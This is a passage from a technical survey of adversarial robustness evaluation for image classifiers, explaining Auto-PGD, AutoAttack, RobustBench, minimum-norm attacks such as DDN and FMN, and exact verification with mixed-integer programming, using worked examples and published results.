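1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
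2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving the step size η, the attack resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. With ε = 8/255, the first step is 16 brightness levels long. If the attack halves η at every checkpoint, its last steps are an eighth of a level long.

These rules deal with the cycles that trap ordinary PGD. In the earlier example, PGD alternated between (1, 0) and (1, 0.25) while the highest loss was at (1, 0.1). Only half of those moves raise the loss, which is below the 75% threshold, so Auto-PGD would halve its step size. If we ignore momentum, it would then return to (1, 0), the better of the two points, and step to (1, 0.125).

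### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

One alternative to cross-entropy is the negative logit margin, which Carlini and Wagner had used. It avoids the probabilities that round to zero, but it still grows with the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits to obtain the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

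DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Adding a constant to all the logits leaves both differences unchanged. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by that constant, which cancels. The table shows this for logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the true class first.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Negative logit margin | DLR |
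|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only if the network misclassifies the image. The loss rises when the second-highest logit approaches the highest while the third does not, which directs the attack towards changing the label.

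AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest logit − average of the third- and fourth-highest)

If the denominator used the third-highest logit alone instead of the average, the loss for a target with that logit would equal −1 everywhere nearby, and its gradient would be zero. The attack makes nine runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. Trying several targets helps because the nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up class. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, robust accuracy was lower under the targeted attack than under the untargeted one for 35 of 36 networks, in one case by 12.5 points.

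To separate the effect of the step-size rules from the effect of the loss, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and several versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, all with the untargeted losses and equal numbers of steps and restarts. The table gives average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

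| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Negative logit margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rules. Replacing cross-entropy reduced average robust accuracy by 4 to 5.5 points, while switching to Auto-PGD reduced it by 1 or 2. DLR improved on the negative logit margin mainly by avoiding bad failures. On individual networks, the negative logit margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

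### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack counts a network as wrong on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes one untargeted run of 100 steps. It lowers the network's confidence in the true class, which is useful against randomised defences.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss makes nine runs of 100 steps. It still works when large logits have wiped out the cross-entropy gradient.
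- FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, follows the decision boundary to find a small perturbation. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, up to 5,000 times per image, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

The results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why the combination helps. The network by Mądry and colleagues has useful gradients, and the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result on it. On each of the other three networks, at least one attack fails badly.

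| Network published by | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

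Targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack in Croce and Hein's tests. It was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, whereas each of the others fell at least 59 points behind on some network. It was weakest on the network by Xiao and colleagues, whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes. FAB found no errors on that network, and Square Attack did best because it needs no gradients.

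### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to check more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them presented at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same image, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The largest drop, from 64.25% to zero, was on an MNIST network. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

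AutoAttack changed the ranking of defences. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.0% for an older network by Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the newer network's accuracy fell to 36.5%, below the older network's 44.0%. The most robust networks all used variations of training on adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. They left out FAB where the randomness had a large effect, because its adversarial examples lie on or very near the decision boundary and a small random change in the network can make it classify them correctly again. Fixed-budget attacks have an advantage here because they overshoot the boundary.

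### RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, which ranks networks by robust accuracy at fixed budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the l-infinity budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet, with an l2 budget of 0.5 for the CIFAR datasets. The organisers run the evaluation themselves, applying each attack only to the images on which the previous attacks failed.

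RobustBench accepts a network only if its gradients are not generally zero, its outputs are deterministic and it runs no optimisation loop when classifying. These rules exclude the main designs that Athalye and colleagues found to mask gradients. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the ranking, but argue that no standard test works reliably on the excluded designs.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of networks that meet the rules. The network by Xiao and colleagues kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 7.4% when the organisers gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. The organisers therefore added an automatic warning for any network on which Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found with any attack.

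MeanSparse, a recent RobustBench entry that adds an operator to an already trained network, shows why the extra column matters. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced this to 73.10%, which moved it from first place to just below a network at 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the same attack reduced another MeanSparse network from 44.78% to 42.25%, so that network also lost first place. The automatic warning flagged neither entry.

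Other attacks have also beaten AutoAttack. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, trained a small neural network to choose the direction of each attack step. With more varied starting points, their attack gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 12 defences they studied. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, measured 76.6% accuracy for a randomised CIFAR-10 network under the version of AutoAttack for random defences. PGD examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 70.6%. The black-box attack had therefore beaten the white-box one, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Habibi and colleagues caution that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further.

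### What one budget reveals about a margin

When AutoAttack succeeds on an image at ε = 8/255, the l-infinity margin is at most 8/255, and when it fails, the margin is probably larger. For one of the MNIST networks in the 2020 re-evaluation, AutoAttack left 93.96% robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, and a verification method proves that the true figure is at least 93.32%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the test images. Most networks have no guarantee this close to the attack result, so the number of images it missed is unknown.

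Robust accuracy at one budget is a single point on the robustness curve. Two networks could both score 50% at 8/255 even if the images that fail have margins near 1/255 in one network and near 7/255 in the other. The perturbations don't show this difference, because Auto-PGD, like PGD, tends to use the whole budget. FAB minimises the perturbation, but RobustBench runs it only on images that both versions of Auto-PGD failed to break, so most of the successful perturbations come from Auto-PGD.

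The fixed budget also affects how realistic the test is. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors recognise almost all images perturbed by AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, and that such detection would prevent most of these attacks in practice. A smaller perturbation might have caused the same error on many of those images and been harder to detect.

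Running AutoAttack at several budgets gives more information about the margins. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does this on 1,024 images for each network. If the attack fails on an image at 3/255 and succeeds at 4/255, the margin is at most 4/255 and probably more than 3/255. But each budget requires another run of the ensemble, and the precision depends on the gaps between budgets. A minimum-norm attack searches for the distance directly, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) compares ensembles of such attacks with AutoAttack.

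## The fast minimum-norm attack: adapting the budget to reach the boundary

A fixed-budget attack usually ends with a perturbation at the edge of its budget, regardless of where the decision boundary is. The simplest way to estimate the distance to the boundary from this result is to keep the perturbation's direction and change its length until the classifier's prediction changes. Ding and colleagues did this with adaptive-norm PGD, which they built to estimate margins while training a network. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) changes the budget at every step, so it can correct the direction and length together.

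### Bisecting along the direction from PGD

Adaptive-norm PGD first runs ordinary PGD with a starting budget, which gives a perturbation δ₁. It then searches the line from the original image x through x + δ₁ for the point where the loss crosses zero. If PGD succeeded, the attack searches between x and x + δ₁. If PGD failed, it searches beyond x + δ₁, up to a preset maximum perturbation length.

The search is a bisection. It tests the middle of the interval, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. Ding and colleagues used ten rounds, which narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original length.

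The earlier example, with the score 1 − x₁ − x₂² and a margin of 0.866 at the origin, shows both cases. With a budget of 0.9, PGD from a starting point off the horizontal axis ended near (0.5, 0.75), where the classifier errs. Bisection in that direction tests lengths of 0.45, 0.675, 0.788 and 0.844, where the classifier is still right, and then 0.872, where it errs. It settles at 0.866, matching the true margin to three decimal places.

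PGD from the origin ended at (0.9, 0) without causing an error. The outward search continues along the axis and meets the boundary at (1, 0), so it returns a distance of 1.0, which overestimates the margin by 15%. This distance is a valid upper bound on the margin, but the search changes only the perturbation's length, so it cannot correct the direction.

The starting budget also affects the result. With a budget of 2, PGD ends near (0.5, 1.94), more than twice as far out as necessary. Bisection shortens this perturbation to 0.908, still 5% above the margin, because the best direction at a distance of 2 differs from the best direction near the boundary. A second run of PGD with 0.908 as its budget, followed by another bisection, gives 0.866. Similarly, each time Ding and colleagues return to an image during training, they start from the length they found for it in the previous pass through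 the data.

Their bisection searches for the point where a smooth version of the logit margin is zero, which can fall short of the decision boundary. The smooth version replaces the highest wrong score with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the wrong scores, so it is zero where the true class has a probability of one half. With two classes that is the boundary, but with three the probabilities there could be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier would still be right. The length can therefore be smaller than the margin, so it isn't a guaranteed upper bound, as the size of a successful perturbation is. To track margins during training, Ding and colleagues used a different attack, which they considered fast and effective for l2 distances.

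### Decoupling direction and norm

That attack is the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), the precursor of FMN. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, designed it to find small l2 perturbations in few steps. DDN keeps a current length ε, which starts at 1, and repeats three operations:

1. Add a step of length α to the perturbation, in the direction that raises the cross-entropy fastest.
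2. Increase ε by 5% if the classifier was right on the image before this step, or reduce it by 5% if the classifier was wrong.
3. Rescale the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, then clip the image to the valid range and round it to the 256 brightness levels.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error. The gradient determines only the direction of each step, and the classifier's prediction determines whether the perturbation's norm grows or shrinks. DDN therefore needs no weight to balance a small perturbation against a high loss.

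The 5% reduction per step follows from the number of steps. The smallest possible change to an image is one brightness level in one pixel value, or 1/255. After rounding, any single change below 1.5/255, about 0.0059, counts as that smallest change. A length that starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per step reaches 0.0059 after 100 steps, which is just enough to produce the smallest change.

Near the boundary, ε alternates between growing and shrinking. A 5% increase followed by a 5% decrease multiplies ε by 0.9975, so each pair of steps shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, and the search becomes finer than 5%. The direction stops changing once the gradient points straight away from the original image, because rescaling then undoes the whole step. This happens at the nearest boundary point, such as (0.5, 0.71) in the example, where the gradient is (1, 1.41), but also at (1, 0), which is farther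 from the origin than the boundary points on either side of it. Like PGD, DDN would never leave the axis if it started exactly on it.

### One step of the fast minimum-norm attack

Pintor, Roli, Brendel and Biggio extended the idea to l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity in 2021, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. FMN first adjusts the budget, then takes a projected gradient step within it. In pseudocode, for an attack that accepts any wrong class:

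```
δ ← 0
best ← none
for each step k from 1 to K:
    set α and γ for step k
    m ← logit margin at x + δ
    g ← gradient of m at x + δ
    if m ≥ 0 and best is none:
        ε ← size of δ + m / (dual norm of g)
    else if m ≥ 0:
        ε ← ε · (1 + γ)
    else:
        if δ is smaller than best:
            best ← δ
        ε ← smaller of ε · (1 − γ) and size of best
    δ ← δ − α · g / (l2 length of g)
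    δ ← project δ onto the budget ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
return best
```

Until FMN finds its first misclassified point, it sets the budget with the margin formula for a linear classifier, which divides the logit margin by the dual norm of its gradient. If the margin is 2 and its gradient has an l1 norm of 100, the estimated remaining l-infinity distance is 0.02. FMN adds this distance to the size of the current perturbation. The estimate is exact when the boundary is flat and the perturbation points straight at it. FMN recomputes the estimate at each step, so a poor one does little harm.

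After the first error, FMN adjusts the budget according to whether the classifier gets the current image right, which is a better guide than the linear formula. If the classifier is right again, the budget is probably only slightly too small, so FMN increases it by a fraction γ. If the classifier is still wrong, FMN reduces the budget by the same fraction to test whether a smaller perturbation also causes an error. FMN also lowers the budget to the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far whenever that is smaller, which can happen because a perturbation may not use its whole budget.

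FMN's gradient step lowers the logit margin. DDN instead lowers the probability of the true class by using cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. For l1, l2 and l-infinity, FMN projects in the same way as PGD. For l0, it keeps the ε largest entries of the perturbation and sets the rest to zero.

The step has an l2 length of α, whichever norm limits the perturbation. A step of l2 length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only 0.018. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for l-infinity, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms.

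Both α and γ shrink during the run on the same schedule, called cosine annealing:

γ(k) = γ_end + ½ (γ_start − γ_end)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Both γ and α fall slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the end. In the published experiments, γ started at 0.05 or 0.3 and ended at 0.0001, while α ended at 0.00001. Large early changes to the budget bring the attack to the boundary, and small late ones stop it from swinging back and forth. If γ stayed at 0.3, the budget would keep changing by 30% at each step.

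FMN can also start from an image that the classifier assigns to another class. In that case, it first runs a ten-step binary search between that image and the original to find a misclassified image closer to the original.

### The example again

FMN's published settings also suit the small example. The table shows ten steps from (0, 0.1), the same start as in the PGD example, with an l2 budget, an initial step size of 1 and an initial γ of 0.3.

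| Step | Change to the budget | Budget | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 | linear estimate | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −27% | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +24% | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.45 | −0.06 |
| 4 | −20% | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 5 | +15% | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.002 |
| 6 | +10% | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.62 | −0.15 |
| 7 | −6% | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.07 |
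| 8 | −3% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| 9 | −1% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −0.01% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The linear estimate overshoots slightly, so the first step crosses the boundary. The budget then swings between too small and too large while the point moves round towards the nearest part of the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.89 just fails to cause an error at step 5, but one of nearly the same length succeeds at step 9 because its direction is better.

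The best perturbation has a length of 0.891, which is 3% above the margin. The decay stops the search before it reaches (0.5, 0.71), so a longer run would do better. Starting γ at 0.05, the other published value, also improves the result. The same ten steps then give a length of 0.875, which is 1% above the margin, and the search does not cross back over the boundary. The attack is less sensitive to the starting budget than bisection because it estimates that budget itself, but it still has settings to choose.

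FMN stays on the axis when it starts from the origin and can't improve on 1.0. An adversarial starting image off the axis or a random start would avoid the problem.

One of FMN's main changes from DDN is how it projects the perturbation. DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, whereas FMN shortens it only if it is longer than ε. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hinders the search in norms other than ℓ2, especially those that favour a few large changes. FMN also needs no initial ε, and it reduces γ over time, whereas DDN keeps γ fixed.

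### Auto-PGD with a changing radius

*Adversarial Frontiers* applies FMN's method to Auto-PGD, the fixed-budget attack inside AutoAttack. The resulting attack, APGDmin, runs once with a changing budget instead of separately at many fixed budgets. It uses the linear estimate to set the initial radius of the ball. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation, and after a failure it expands the radius. Cosine annealing makes these changes smaller over the run.

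APGDmin adjusts two parts of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD's step size starts at twice the budget, so a step that suited the old radius may be too long for a smaller one. APGDmin therefore scales the step size by the same factor as the radius. When ordinary Auto-PGD halves its step size at a checkpoint, it returns to the point with the highest loss. That point is often far past the boundary, so APGDmin returns to its best adversarial example instead.

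For l2 and l-infinity, everything else stays as in Auto-PGD, including momentum. The l1 version has no momentum and changes only some of the pixel values at each step. It also keeps Croce and Hein's exact projection, whereas FMN projects first and then clips. APGDmin can use either cross-entropy or the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, and *Adversarial Frontiers* treats the two versions as separate attacks.

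### Three other routes to the boundary

DeepFool replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. In the example, the approximation at the origin depends only on x₁, so DeepFool goes straight to (1, 0) and finishes with the same 15% overestimate. It does not then move along the boundary to shorten the perturbation. DeepFool can still work well on ordinary networks. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues measured a median l2 perturbation of 0.27 for DeepFool and 0.32 for 1,000 steps of DDN, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks, DeepFool's median was 0.96 and DDN's was 0.59. DDN's median is an upper bound on the median margin, so DeepFool alone would have overstated that margin by more than 60%.

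Carlini and Wagner's attack adds a penalty for correct classification to the size of the perturbation and minimises the total:

‖δ‖₂² + C · max(logit margin at x + δ, 0)

A change of variables keeps every pixel within the valid range, so the attack needs no clipping. But C is hard to choose. In the example, if C is below 1, the minimum is at (C/2, 0), where the classifier is still right. If C is above 1, the minimum is at one of the two nearest boundary points. This threshold differs from image to image, and if C is far too high, an attack with a limited number of steps tends to produce an unnecessarily large perturbation. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. The attack therefore repeats its optimisation for several values of C. With nine values and up to 10,000 steps for each, it took more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet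 images and found perturbations with a mean l2 size of 0.47. DDN took under 10 minutes with 100 steps and its mean was 0.38, though it failed on 0.4% of the images.

Other attacks stay close to the boundary and move along it towards the original image. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, repeatedly approximates the boundary as flat and projects onto it, taking a small extra step to make sure it crosses. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) starts from an image that the classifier gets wrong, finds the boundary by binary search, and then takes the step along it that most reduces the distance to the original, within a limited region. In the example, an attack starting at (0, 2) would reach (0, 1) and then follow the curve to (0.5, 0.71). This route avoids C, but both attacks have to solve a small optimisation problem at every step. FAB also computes a gradient for every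 class, which is slow when there are many classes.

### The 2021 comparison

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with these attacks on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images for each network. They allowed about 1,000 forward passes per run. In one version, they ran each attack 10 to 16 times on an image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation. In the other, they chose one group of settings for all the images.

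The table gives the median perturbation on the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues. The first number in each cell is for settings chosen per image, and the second is for shared settings. Every perturbation is an upper bound on a margin, so smaller numbers are better.

| Attack | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 8 / 11 | 3.04 / 4.28 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.032 / 0.034 |
| BB | 8 / 28 | 3.75 / 7.02 | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.032 / 0.044 |
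| FAB | – | 4.79 / – | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.033 / 0.038 |
| DDN | – | – | 0.64 / 0.66 | – |
| Carlini and Wagner | – | – | 0.67 / 0.86 | – |

When settings were chosen for each image, the attacks performed similarly in l2 and l-infinity, and FMN's clearest advantage was in l1. The attacks differed more when each used the same settings for all images. BB's median l0 perturbation rose from 8 changes to 28, while FMN's rose only to 11. The results with shared settings are a better guide to practical use, since few researchers can tune an attack separately for every image. DDN, which supports only l2, was about as good as FMN in that norm.

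The MNIST results varied more. On a network trained against l-infinity attacks, the median l2 perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's attack was 4.22, even with settings chosen per image, while FMN's was 1.23. The penalty method would therefore have overstated the typical margin by a factor of at least three. However, it ran for at most 250 steps for each value of C, far fewer than in Rony and colleagues' experiments. On a network trained with provable bounds, DDN found a smaller median perturbation than FMN, 0.79 compared with 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images may have hindered FMN at the start.

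FMN often came close to its final result quickly. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, it needed 14 to 22 forward passes in l-infinity to get within 10% of the perturbation size it had after 1,000. In l1 it needed 31 to 85, while BB needed 34 to 674. DDN was faster than FMN in l2 on all three networks. FMN's l-infinity queries were also faster than those of BB and FAB on the network in the table, taking 25 milliseconds each, compared with 61 for BB and 85 for FAB.

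One FMN run also returns a distance for every image, so a researcher can draw a robustness curve without rerunning the attack, by counting how many distances exceed each ε. At an l2 budget of 0.5, this count gave 65.5% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained on DDN examples, slightly below the 66.4% from the best evaluation at the time. With only 1,000 images, sampling error alone could account for a difference of that size.

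Pintor and colleagues also tested FMN against PGD at fixed budgets on two ordinary ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries per image for each attack.

| Norm and budget | ResNet18: PGD | ResNet18: FMN | VGG16: PGD | VGG16: FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| l2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| l-infinity, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

The percentages are success rates. FMN matched or beat PGD in every case, although PGD has the easier task of staying within a known budget. The l-infinity comparison may be unfair to PGD because the smallest step size Pintor and colleagues tried for it was 0.001. If that is a change in pixel value, it is two and a half times the budget, so every step would have been long enough to cross the entire ball. The budget is about a tenth of one brightness level, which is too small a change to be stored in an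 ordinary 8-bit image file.

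## Attacks checked against exact solvers on small networks

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin but does not show how loose that bound is. For small networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, a solver can compute the margin exactly, so researchers can measure how much attacks overestimate it.

### Turning a network into linear constraints

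Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the search for the margin as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here the quantity is the size of the perturbation. The constraints require the perturbed input to be a valid image, each neuron's output to be computed correctly from its inputs, and a wrong class to score at least as high as the true one.

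Most of a network's arithmetic is already linear. Each ReLU needs one extra variable, a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Suppose the neuron's input z always lies between −2 and 3. Its output y is then correct exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ z + 2(1 − a), and a is 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, which the second allows only when z is not positive. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, which the first allows only when z is not negative. For an l-infinity margin, the program also has a variable t, keeps every pixel's change between −t and t, and minimises t.

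Once the solver has fixed every on/off variable, only an ordinary linear program remains. Take a network whose input is a single number, starting at 0, and whose logit margin is

g(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 3 · ReLU(−x − 0.5).

| ReLU | Range of x | Logit margin | Nearest error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | −0.5 and above | 1 − 0.5x | x = 2 | 2 |
| on | −0.5 and below | 2.5 + 2.5x | x = −1 | 1 |

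The margin is therefore 1. A gradient attack that starts at 0 moves right, because the ReLU is off at 0 and has no effect on the gradient. It meets the boundary at 2, so it overestimates the margin by a factor of two.

### Why exact search does not scale

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which was already a problem for *Reluplex*, an early solver, on networks of only 300 ReLUs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that Reluplex first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLU constraints, then repairs violations of those constraints and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary.

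Tjeng and colleagues reduced the number of cases by calculating bounds on each neuron's input. If the input cannot become negative within the allowed perturbations, the ReLU is always on and needs no on/off variable. In an MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of 312 remained undecided at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. The number of undecided ReLUs affects the running time more than the total number does. Of two networks with 4,804 ReLUs each, one averaged 121 undecided ReLUs and 3.5 seconds per image, and the other averaged 546 and 136 seconds.

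No such shortcut is likely to work for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that checking whether a ReLU network can violate a linear property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network, but an efficient method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient solution. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard with a single hidden layer. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether an adversarial attack exists, meaning an input within ε that changes the prediction, is also NP-complete.

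The proofs use the fact that ReLUs can compute logical formulas. If A, B and C are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute many such clauses and make an error only if all of them equal 1. Finding an adversarial example then means finding values that satisfy the whole formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem called 3-SAT. (A full proof must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1.)

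*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the l1 margin within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons, unless every NP problem has an efficient solution. These are worst-case results, however, and Marro and Lombardi note that their proofs use specially built networks and do not address how often such networks occur in practice.

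### Lower bounds from verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no error exists within a given radius. If it succeeds, the radius is a lower bound on the margin. Running a verifier at several radii narrows the range in which the margin can lie. For one input to an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Katz and colleagues placed the l-infinity margin between 0.025 and 0.05. Verification usually takes longer at larger radii. For another input, the proof took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

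Tjeng and colleagues distinguish complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, from incomplete ones, which are faster but sometimes give no answer. An incomplete verifier checks a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. If that set contains an error, the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce it.

The resulting lower bounds can be very loose. On small MNIST networks that had not been trained for robustness, the best incomplete verifier's average l-infinity bound was less than half the exact average. If a verifier proves a radius of 0.05 and an attack succeeds at 0.11, the margin could be anywhere between the two, so the attack's distance might be almost exact or more than twice the true margin.

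### The adversarial examples that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues tested 11 combinations of network and l-infinity budget on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver determined whether an adversarial example existed within the budget for every test image in five cases, all on MNIST. Four of these cases used convolutional networks from certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The fifth used a fully connected network trained on PGD examples.

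The table compares the share of images that each network misclassified under PGD with the exact share. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and that had an adversarial example.

| Network | Budget | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
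| PGD training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Certified training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Certified training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Certified training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded.

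Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact margins and ran PGD from one random start per image to find out which ones it missed. PGD nearly always succeeded when the margin was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the margin approached ε. Their explanation is that errors usually fill more of the ball when the margin is small, so PGD reaches one from a larger share of starting points.

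In the one-ReLU example with a budget of 1.2, the only errors lie between −1.2 and −1. PGD finds them if it starts to the left of −0.5, which happens in 29% of random starts. From any other point it moves right and stops at 1.2, where the classifier is still correct. Several restarts would help here and might have found some of the examples that PGD missed on MNIST.

These misses can distort robust accuracy much more than they distort margin estimates. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.098, and PGD fails with a budget of 0.1 but succeeds with 0.105. The image wrongly counts as robust at 0.1, but the estimated margin is only 7% too high. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that a network could look robust to PGD if training pushed most of its adversarial examples to distances just under the budget.

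### The gap for Carlini and Wagner's attack

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) directly measured the error in the distance an attack finds. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, and trained a second version on PGD examples. For ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used Reluplex to search for a closer adversarial example by bisecting the distance to a precision of 0.001.

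| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| PGD | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Each distance in the table is to one chosen wrong class. An image's margin is the smallest of its distances to the nine wrong classes, so the average error in the margin could differ from these figures. The sample is also small, and Carlini and colleagues drew no conclusion from the six l1 searches that finished on the ordinary network.

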